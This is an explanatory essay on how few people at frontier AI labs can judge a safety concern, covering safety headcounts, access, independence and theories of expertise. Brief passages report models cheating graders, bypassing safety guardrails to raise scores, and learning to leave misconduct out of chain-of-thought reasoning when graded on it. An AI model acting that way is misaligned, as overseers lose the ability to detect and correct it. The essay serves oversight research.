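# How few people inside frontier AI labs can judge a given safety concern, and whom to consult

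## What does it take to judge a safety concern in a frontier AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety concern is an unconfirmed belief, held by someone who works at one, that something in its research, models or conduct could cause serious harm. The concern may be an early sign of disaster or just the result of misreading a chart. Working out which takes knowledge that, for some concerns, very few people have.

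Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl set out to help insiders at AI companies, who kept asking how to get an expert's view of something worrying without giving away confidential information, according to *Third Opinion* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS). Over about a year, Koch and Nebl talked with more than 50 people in the field (the notes to a later podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, put the figure at over 100). In December 2024 they launched Third Opinion, a service that puts an insider's question to outside experts anonymously (OAISIS, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, 2024).

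The founders listed several reasons why that is hard. Staff have signed confidentiality agreements, there is little precedent for what is acceptable, and approaching an outside expert directly can put someone's position at risk. The research is also at the "bleeding edge", so few people may understand any given concern, and even a clever and willing colleague may be unable to help.

Koch and Nebl, who were building a service to fill this gap, wrote that this "may" happen and gave no figure for how often it does. Still, the way labs work makes it plausible.

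### Who does what in a lab

A lab first pretrains a model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Post-training is everything the lab does afterwards to make the model useful and well behaved. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws on off-the-record conversations with lab leaders, reports that a lab makes only a few big pretraining runs a year but improves post-training more or less continuously.

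Other teams do work connected to training. Evaluation teams try to find out what a model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon. Alignment teams study whether a model does what its developers intend, even when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. Security teams protect the weights from theft. Inference teams make the finished model run fast and cheaply.

These jobs require different skills, though people can move between them. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning (a training method explained below), pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects. Anthropic evidently thinks that good engineers can learn alignment work, but that doesn't mean they could judge an alignment problem before learning it.

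Labs divide work more finely than their department names suggest. In the largest labs, the people who train models to reason are often separate from the rest of post-training, and one group may work on training algorithms while another shapes the model's character. The core modelling teams stay small even as the companies grow. Interconnects calls the exact arrangement at each lab "a closely guarded secret". Labs also compartmentalise, restricting knowledge of a project to the staff they have admitted to it.

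Labs also have models that the public has never used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who discussed the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, including a research version of Anthropic's Claude that had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some thought researchers would find a way to control such models, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't say how many held each view, but such a large disagreement among people so close to the work suggests that working inside a lab is not enough to settle a concern.

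Outsiders learn about such models partly through risk reports, in which a lab argues in writing how much danger its models pose and why. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that did better than its best public one, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Readers of a risk report get the lab's reasoning and whatever evidence the lab chose to include, but not the chance to try the model.

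### Scores and written reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes a very large number of attempts at tasks. A grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For a maths problem with a known answer, the grader can be a few lines of code. A long research task has no answer key, so the grader is often a second AI model that reads the attempt and scores it.

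The lab specifies the scoring, and the model learns whatever scores well, which is sometimes cheating. Mills reports that more capable systems are better at cheating, and that some will bypass a safety guardrail if doing so raises the score.

A modern model usually writes out its reasoning step by step, in more or less ordinary language, before it answers or acts. Safety staff value this text, called the chain of thought, because a model that is about to cheat on a test will often write that it is about to cheat. Monitorability is how well a human or machine can detect what the model is doing or planning to do by reading its chain of thought. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI researchers wrote that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and answers alone, but they worried that changes in training could destroy this advantage. *Chain of Thought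 Monitorability* (2025), an earlier joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called the method promising, imperfect and possibly fragile.

The fragility is easiest to see when a grader reads the chain of thought and marks an attempt down because the reasoning admits to something bad. The model can then raise its score either by no longer doing the bad thing or by no longer mentioning it, and the score doesn't show which happened.

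### Expertise, access and independence

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of labs, think that publishing more would not be enough to let everyone judge a safety concern. Many of the details that matter are rightly confidential, interpreting them takes expertise, and outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself. A good judge of a safety concern therefore needs access, expertise and independence, and people who have one of these often lack another.

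Safety-relevant expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to tell whether a particular concern is well founded and how serious it is. A person may have it for one concern and lack it for another, whatever their general standing. In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help create bioweapons, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. Judging that warning takes knowledge of what is hard about making a pathogen and of how to get the most out of a model, and one person rarely has both. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argued that no single individual or team could have all the expertise that outside scrutiny needs. They thought that perhaps only a few people in government had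 the expertise needed on biological weapons.

Access means that the lab lets someone see the data, code, model or documents on which a judgement depends. Limited access lets a person type questions into the model and read the replies, while deeper access lets them inspect the weights, retrain the model, or test a version without its safety guardrails to see the worst it can do. Brundage and colleagues would add incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff, since some concerns are about what the lab knew and when. The lab normally decides who gets any of this, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever controls access can in effect veto the scrutiny.

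Inside access may be less useful than outsiders imagine. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group, guessed that a job inside a lab would help about as much as seeing all the semi-public information about AI 2.5 months early. Shlegeris also estimated that, even with compartmentalisation, a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive.

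The 2.5-month estimate is one person's guess, though lab staff whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar median. It applies to someone who talks to lab researchers all the time, and it is an average over everything worth knowing. A concern about one particular training run may depend on a fact that doesn't reach outsiders even as a rumour. Shlegeris also assumed that labs release new models quickly, and warned that the gap would grow if they stopped doing so. According to Mills's sources, labs were holding back their strongest models by November 2026, so 2.5 months is probably too low now.

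Independence means having no job, money or loyalty that depends on the answer. Most lab employees aren't independent. Many have a large part of their wealth in company shares, and *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) cites a financial adviser to newly rich tech workers who says such clients often worry about their good fortune changing. The problem extends outside the labs. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few people to do an audit. They suggest barring only the lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company and requiring everyone else to disclose theirs. The person who raised the concern isn't independent either, because their reputation could suffer if it turns out to be nothing.

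Usually the three are spread around roughly like this:

| | Expertise | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the concern | Good on their own part of the system, patchier on the consequences | Good for their own project, often poor for the next one | Low: job, shares, and now a stake in being right |
| Colleague on another team | General; may never have used the technique in question | Partial, less where the lab compartmentalises | Low: same employer, same shares |
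| Manager | Broad, seldom deep | Wide, and can ask for more | Lowest if the concern would delay the manager's own project |
| Outside researcher | A few people have it | Public models and papers, unless the lab grants more | Often good, though some hold shares or need the lab's goodwill |
| Regulator | Thin, except in fields such as weapons | What the law or the lab provides, mostly documents | Usually good towards the lab; politics is another matter |

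Every cell has exceptions, but it is hard to think of a common position that scores well in every column, and improving one column can make another worse. A lab can give an outside researcher access by hiring them, but the researcher then loses their independence. An outsider who depends on the lab for continued access also loses some independence, though less than an employee does.

People also mistake expertise for the ability to repeat a test and reach an independent verdict. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, for which researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The Kenyan team clearly had expertise, and its members are co-authors of the test's report, but the published record doesn't show them running any of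 the models. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether the team could have repeated the test and reached its own verdict.

Few outside researchers can judge a safety concern. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a handful of well-resourced organisations have the capacity for rigorous outside evaluation. Regulators are entitled to some documents. For example, Buck Shlegeris mentions a Californian law, SB 53, that requires labs to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally. But someone must still be able to tell whether the argument in such a report holds.

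### A contract and a training error

Concerns differ greatly in how much of this apparatus they need. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, described an agreement she had seen that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

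Most adults can form a view on whether such terms are acceptable after reading two paragraphs, and any competent employment lawyer can help with the legal side. In the forum thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, one commenter who had not seen the contracts made a reasoned argument that the terms were unenforceable, using only press reports and general principles of contract law. The commenter warned that Californian law might change the analysis, but a phone call to a Californian lawyer could fill that gap.

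Judging these terms required no rare expertise, but lack of access had kept them from being judged. The people who knew the contract best had promised not to mention it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had been unaware of the provision and that the company had never enforced it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. About a week after the first press report, OpenAI released most former employees from the clauses and promised not to cancel their equity, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) records.

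An engineer might discover that a bug let a grader read the model's chain of thought during part of its training. This has happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and one such error at Anthropic went unnoticed for a long time, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The safety concern is whether the error taught the model to leave things out of its written reasoning.

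The engineer can't settle the concern by reading the model's reasoning, because the evidence would be the absence of a remark the model used to make. They need to know what share of the attempts the bug affected and whether the grader's scores shifted when it could see the reasoning. They also need to know the total amount of reinforcement learning, since a push too weak to measure in any one attempt can add up over an enormous number of them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* points out that this total is commercially sensitive. Someone also has to decide whether the usual tests of monitorability would detect the loss of a remark that the model once made in one of every thousand attempts.

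A lawyer, a board member or an engineer who works on pretraining can follow that explanation, but they can't tell from it whether the push was strong enough to matter. Judging that is easier for people who have run such training and watched how quickly different habits of reasoning change under pressure. Those who have done so at the largest scale work at the labs.

### Are most concerns like the contract?

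A sceptic could accept all this and reply that the training error is an unusual case, and that most of what worries people inside labs is broken promises, hurried releases, bad contracts and managers who don't listen, which a sensible outsider can judge perfectly well. The example Koch and Nebl spelled out of a question someone might bring to Third Opinion was about OpenAI's exit terms. The sceptic could also cite Shlegeris's argument that most of what researchers know about the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals doesn't depend on the training details that labs keep secret.

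The objection is probably right about many concerns, perhaps most. It is weaker when a complaint about conduct depends on a technical question. Suppose an employee says, "We promised to test the model properly before release, and we didn't," and the manager answers that the shorter test was good enough. Somebody then has to know whether it was. Concerns also differ in importance. If one concern in twenty needs rare expertise, and that one is about whether a model is hiding its intentions, being able to judge the other nineteen is not very reassuring.

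One could test the objection by taking a series of real, anonymised concerns from labs' internal channels or an advice service and recording who was able to resolve each one. If the sceptic is right, lawyers and general engineers will have settled most of them, and specialists who review the same cases afterwards will seldom overturn the result. It would count against the sceptic if generalists often felt sure and specialists often disagreed with them. As of mid-2025, none of the large labs published figures on the outcomes of concerns that staff raised internally.

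The closest current work is an anonymous survey by AIWI and Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns could arise, what stops people from speaking up and how concerns are evaluated, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Because participants volunteer and may skip any question, the results can better show what kinds of concerns exist than how common each is. The survey will also tend to miss concerns that employees dropped after finding no one who could understand the problem.

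## How many people have the relevant expertise?

The published counts cover people who work on AI safety, most of whom could not judge a given safety concern. Two counts for the same labs, made within about a year of each other, differ more than fourfold.

### Two counts of safety staff

The first count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), covers the whole world. It lists every organisation known to do technical safety research, meaning research on AI systems themselves rather than on laws or policy, and estimates the number of full-time equivalents at each (two half-time researchers make one). The total was 604 people at 67 active organisations, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so people work on policy, governance and advocacy, including five at AIWI. Some of these 500 could judge a concern about a broken promise, but probably few could judge one about a training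 error.

Most of the 604 work outside the big labs. The count includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta, and doesn't list xAI. The author estimated these numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, making what the post calls "an intuitive guess". At the large labs, the author counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

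The second count covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (March 2026), gives a rough estimate that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an item in an online news digest, reports Olson's figures as roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at the four labs, or 3.4%. It adds that OpenAI reportedly has about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three.

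If those last two numbers belong to the same tally, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 people combined, compared with 70 in the 2025 count. Growth and some missed staff could explain that gap, but they can't plausibly explain the gap at OpenAI, 200 compared with 15, so the two counts must cover different jobs. Mentat points out that Olson didn't define "safety" and that alignment research, policy, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and trust and safety (dealing with abusive users) are different kinds of work. The 2025 count is probably closer to the number of people who do safety research that outsiders can see, and Olson's to the number whose job description mentions safety.

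Neither count handles part-time safety work well. The 2025 count acknowledges that large numbers of lab staff may work on safety some of the time. An engineer who builds graders for reinforcement learning, and spends a day a week checking whether models are cheating them, is probably in neither total. That engineer could easily be the best person to ask about a faulty grader.

### Is the larger field undercounted?

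Several readers thought the 2025 count was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed organisations that the author had never come across and promised to add.

A third reader noticed that the author's figures for past years had risen between versions. The 2022 version showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 version showed more than 100. If each revision adds people who were already doing the work, the current version is presumably missing people too. The reader calculated that the true number could be 50–100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

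The author explained a problem with this calculation in reply. The earlier version assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily, while the later version uses its present size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind is therefore listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. Some of the upward revision comes from this assumption, not from adding people the earlier version missed.

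Other errors make the counts too high. A reader found that the 2025 data listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and the author removed the duplicate. A commenter on the predecessor, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), checked the five people on one Cambridge centre's page and found that the estimate had already counted one of them under another institute and that a second didn't seem to work on safety.

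Still, people missing from the count look like the bigger problem, and 1,000 technical researchers in 2025 seems a reasonable guess. At the 21% annual growth rate the author fitted to the data, that would be around 1,250 by the end of 2026. Much higher estimates use a wider definition. *Safety Research & Resources* cites the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the labs and in universities whom the narrower count leaves out.

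### Specialities

Those 1,250 people do many kinds of work that have little in common. Adding up the 604 people by the category that the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organisation produces this:

| Category | People | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30), 13 others |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29), Transluce (15), seven others |
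| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), Apollo Research (19) |
| Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI (15), 13 others |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | Three university groups |
| AI security | 21 | Five small organisations |
| AI control (limiting the harm a disobedient model can do) | 11 | Redwood Research (10), Luthien (1) |
| Systems of many AIs | 11 | Two groups |
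| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 4 | Geodesic |
| Everything else | 34 | Forecasting, theory and other small fields |

The table is cruder than it looks because it puts each organisation in a single category. It counts all 40 people it lists at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, although the company also has an alignment team. The four people it lists under chain-of-thought monitoring all belong to Geodesic, a group founded in 2025. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published on this subject, so four is certainly too low. The true number might be closer to a few dozen, but that is a guess.

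Some of the larger numbers are too high for this purpose. The 190 people in the miscellaneous category include the staff of MATS, which trains new researchers, and of a London centre that hosts research programmes. The 29 people who study the safety of reinforcement learning all work in universities, which don't have the computing power to train models at the scale of a frontier lab.

The table also has no category for biology. Virologists and weapons specialists have much of the expertise needed to judge a concern about bioweapons, but nobody counts them as AI safety staff.

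### From a whole lab to a handful

A company with thousands of employees could have very few people suited to judge a particular concern. Suppose one arises about a single training project at a lab the size of Anthropic, which had roughly 5,000 staff in June 2026 according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real project.

| | Low | Middle | High |
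|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the lab | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Safety staff | 40 | 170 | 500 |
| Know the speciality | 2 | 17 | 100 |
| Admitted to the project | 1 | 8 | 75 |
| Not responsible for the work | 0 or 1 | 4 | 50 |

The low column starts with the 40 people in the 2025 count. The assumptions are that one in 20 knows the speciality, half of those have been admitted to the project, and half of those admitted had no part in the work. The middle column applies Olson's 3.4% to the whole staff, with one in ten of that group assumed to know the speciality, then halves the number twice, as in the low column. The high column's assumptions are that a tenth of the staff work on safety at least some of the time, a fifth of those know the speciality, three quarters of those specialists can see the project, and two thirds of the people who can see it aren't responsible for it.

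The estimates range from zero to 50 people. The claim that only a handful of people at a lab can judge a concern therefore depends on assumptions like those in the first two columns, which nobody outside the labs has the data to check. The proportion admitted to the project probably varies most, because some labs compartmentalise far more than others and some projects are much more secret.

Multiplying the steps also wrongly treats them as unrelated, since the people admitted to a secret project are mostly those who work on it. If eight specialists have access, seven of them could well have helped design the training run, leaving one who didn't, rather than the four we would get by multiplying.

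Starting with safety staff may instead make the estimate too low. The engineers who run reinforcement learning are often well placed to judge a training error, but the second row excludes all of them. Including them could easily double or triple the number of people with the expertise. The bottom row would increase less, because those engineers are also the most likely to have built the thing in question.

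A more direct method would be to describe one concern in detail to several specialists and ask each to name everyone who could judge it. The pool would be small if their lists had mostly the same ten names, and much larger than any one specialist knew if the lists hardly overlapped. A lab could do this internally in an afternoon for the kinds of concern it most expects.

Hiring makes the top row grow much faster than the bottom one. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, so its staff has grown nearly sixtyfold in three and a half years. Much of the current hiring is for sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while research made up 12%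 and 7%. Job listings are a poor guide to current staff, since one listing can lead to ten hires or none. But a lab can probably double in size without doubling the number of people who could judge a training error.

### Teams that close and people who leave

Closing a safety team rarely destroys expertise, because its members go to work elsewhere. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to align AI systems smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, complained that OpenAI gave computing power and other resources to product teams instead, and he went to Anthropic to build a new alignment team. Lazzaro (2024), writing in Fortune that month, suggested that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping Anthropic attract researchers. Leike's move did not change the number of alignment researchers worldwide, but OpenAI lost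 someone who knew its systems, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly after a person leaves.

Six senior safety leaders, including Leike, left OpenAI in about two years, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy team, also joined Anthropic. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler went into non-profit work, and Brundage later led the proposal described above for auditing labs. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026.

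By then OpenAI had closed a second team, Mission Alignment. It created the team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, moving its six members to various research and product teams. Anyone counting from team pages would have subtracted six people, although all six had new posts at the company. They may have gained access to more of the work but also begun reporting to the people whose work they might need to question.

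The same trade-off applies to OpenAI's wider reorganisation. After Heidecke's departure, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, who became vice-president for research and safety. Chen said this would bring safety into decisions about models and releases earlier. He also wrote that coordinating safety work was harder than ever because OpenAI now trains models much faster and releases them at shorter intervals. If the number of models doubles while the number of specialists stays the same, each concern gets half the attention, and a headcount won't show the change.

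Anthropic has recently moved people in the opposite direction. It was transferring more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects, over twice as many people as its entire safety staff in the 2025 count. Its safety headcount will jump well before the number of people with enough experience to judge a safety concern does.

Departures have continued at several labs. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma (Tech Brew, *One exit after another*, 2026). In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

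Dismissals may affect more people than those who lose their jobs. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports the three researchers' warning that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and from working with independent experts. Three people are about 1% of OpenAI's safety staff on the higher count, but if the warning is right, some of the other 99% will stop giving anyone a frank opinion.

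Labs hire some of their specialists from universities. About 125 of the 604 people in the 2025 count belong to university research groups. New York University's Alignment Research Group, which had five people under Sam Bowman, closed in 2024. By then, Bowman was working at Anthropic.

Outside evaluators have grown the most. METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute all began in 2023. By 2025 they had 100 technical staff between them, a sixth of the field. Other governments lag behind. The 2025 count lists 50 people at the European AI Office and ten at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it puts all 60 under governance, so it is hard to tell how many could assess a training run.

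## Why can an able colleague fail to see whether a concern is sound?

An employee may show a worrying result to a clever colleague who can't tell whether it matters. Koch and Nebl attribute this to the novelty of the research, but there are more ordinary causes too. The colleague may work in a different speciality, not know what happened during a particular training run, or lack permission to see the evidence. There may be no earlier case to compare it with. Or an AI system may have done the work without anyone reading it closely. Hiring more specialists would help with only some of these problems.

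### Talking about the work and doing it

From the mid-1990s the sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. By the end of the decade he was joining in their technical conversations, although he couldn't run the experiments or work through the mathematics. Collins and Robert Evans drew on this experience to classify expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They defined contributory expertise as enough to add to a field's science, and interactional expertise as enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do.

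Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that someone who spends long enough in specialists' company can gain interactional expertise, the ability to make technical judgements as good as the specialists' without being able to do the work. In principle, no test that uses conversation alone could distinguish such a person from a specialist. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and they expect the fluency to fade if the person loses touch with practitioners. Reading papers doesn't produce this expertise. In their ranking, summarised in the online notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), people who know a field only from its literature are a level lower and may not know what the field considers important.

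Most lab employees are probably at that lower level for most of their employer's specialities. An engineer who works on pretraining has read some papers about dangerous-capability tests and sometimes has lunch with an evaluator, but hasn't spent years immersed in the field.

Even real interactional expertise has a fairly definite limit, which an exchange from 2000 illustrates. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave project, had studied noise in a prototype with 40-metre arms and was going to build machines with 4-kilometre arms. Using an argument from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins told the project's director, Barry Barish, that nobody understood the noise well enough to build the big machines with confidence. Barish replied that the prototype was already about as quiet as the big machines needed to be, and that making it 100 times longer was engineering.

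An employee who takes a specialist's worry to a manager is in much the same position as Collins. Collins could state the worry, follow the reply and recognise that it might be decisive, but he couldn't check the prototype himself for an unexplained source of noise.

A colleague with only interactional expertise can ask whether the author has ruled out the obvious innocent explanations, whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts, and what people who disagree would say. But they can't check the facts themselves. If the author says that a jump in a curve is abnormal, someone who has never produced such a curve has to take that on trust. According to an American Scientist review of their book, Collins and Evans's major insight is that this kind of expertise is sometimes adequate. For a safety concern, it is adequate when the dispute is about reasoning, but not when it is about whether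 a measurement is any good.

Colleagues who work near a problem but not on it may also be too sure of their judgment. Collins and Evans describe the "core-set", the people directly involved in a scientific dispute, often only a dozen or so. Members of the core-set keep hearing each other's counter-arguments, so they are slow to become certain. Scientists just outside it hear a condensed version and make up their minds sooner. If labs work the same way, "I'm not sure" from a specialist could be more informative than either "that's nothing" or "that's terrifying" from someone on the next team. This is only an analogy, because the evidence comes from academic science.

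One gravitational-wave scientist complained that after two years the project manager still didn't know what it meant to do that kind of detection. The managers thought their broader job was, if anything, more technical. Collins and Evans partly agree with the managers. They think someone who has done real work in a related science has "referred expertise", a sense of what such work involves, and will manage better for it. A manager like this can probably tell whether the person raising a concern has been careful, but not necessarily whether that person is right.

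### What AI experts know about safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how much people skilled in machine learning also know about safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In the survey, 111 respondents rated their familiarity with four safety concepts and four machine-learning concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

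| Concept | Rough meaning | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser | 77% | 80% |
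| Machine learning algorithms | The methods of the field in general | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic way to predict yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that errs least on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on each other | 41% | 44% |

The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

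These numbers are an imperfect measure of understanding. Almost everyone who trains a neural network does some version of empirical risk minimisation, yet 43% of the respondents hardly knew the term. Some of those who didn't know "scalable oversight" may likewise have thought about the problem without knowing its name. Someone can also know all four safety terms and be useless at judging a training run.

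Familiarity with safety concepts was somewhat related to opinion. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. That could be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and the correlations were weak (no reported correlation between the safety concepts and the main beliefs was stronger than 0.30). Respondents also read a short article, which in most cases warned about advanced technology, and barely changed their minds. A memo about a specific fault differs from a general warning, but this result is still mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a concern to a colleague in two pages.

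The survey has serious limits. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, only 18 worked in industry, and most of the ten safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The answers date from January 2025 or earlier, and awareness of safety research has probably grown since. The survey is decent evidence that a person can be good at machine learning and know little about safety research, but it can't be used to estimate how common such people are at Anthropic or OpenAI.

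### What only the people who ran it know

Some knowledge doesn't belong to any speciality. In a blog post that Willison (2025) quotes, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, explained how ideas get into large models. He wrote that most start as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger run. A big run mostly involves keeping an enormous computer system working, with "weird edge cases and things you didn't expect".

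The people who looked after a training run might remember that a dip on the chart was a batch of failed machines, that somebody changed the mix of data halfway through, or that a grader gave nonsense scores for six hours before anyone noticed. An equally skilled colleague who sees only the finished chart can't tell whether a dip has a boring explanation.

Much of this is written down somewhere but is hard to find. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports that the company ran on Slack, so decisions and technical notes ended up in fast-moving chat threads. French-Owen remembered receiving about ten emails in his whole time there. The shared code mixed work by Google veterans with throwaway files by new PhDs, and nobody enforced a common style. A patient colleague could perhaps reconstruct an old training run from this material, but it would usually be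 quicker to find someone who was there.

Fast growth makes that harder. OpenAI went from a little over 1,000 people to over 3,000 during French-Owen's year there, and by the end of it about 70% of his colleagues had been there for less time than he had. If a concern was about a model that OpenAI had trained 18 months earlier, most of the company had joined after the training run.

The person who knows may also be someone nobody thinks to ask. Collins and Evans discuss Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl accident had contaminated the hills. The farmers had kept sheep near a nuclear plant for decades and knew how their animals and the rainwater behaved there, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the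 scientists, and that the scientists needed only to be willing to learn from them. At a lab, the farmers' counterpart might be a contractor who wrote test questions, or a junior engineer who was on call the weekend in question.

Sometimes even the people who ran an experiment can't be sure what it showed. *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, summarises the problem Collins called the experimenter's regress. In frontier science, the best way to check a result is often to confirm that the apparatus works, but the best way to confirm that is to see whether it gives the right result. Collins, whose example was Joseph Weber's early attempts to detect gravitational waves, thought there is usually no purely rational way out of this circle.

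A new safety test can create the same circular problem. If the result is that a model can't plan a cyberattack, either the model is incapable or the test is bad, and a colleague who reads the report can't tell which. AI researchers are better off than Weber was, because they can train a model to have the ability and see whether the test detects it. But that takes computing power and a copy of the model, so it is mostly an option for the team that already has both.

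### Agreeing on the facts and not on the alarm

Suppose two engineers agree that a model hid a mistake from its users in four of 10,000 test conversations. One finds this frightening, while the other expected more cases. They have no factual dispute to resolve, and neither can point to past cases that show whether this rate leads to trouble.

Machine-learning researchers have measured how much they disagree when reviewing papers, a task with far more precedent than judging safety concerns. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, uses committees of expert reviewers to decide which papers to accept. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits that experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023)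 reports a larger repeat from 2021, in which the reviewers didn't know that a second committee had the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Splits to expect from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |

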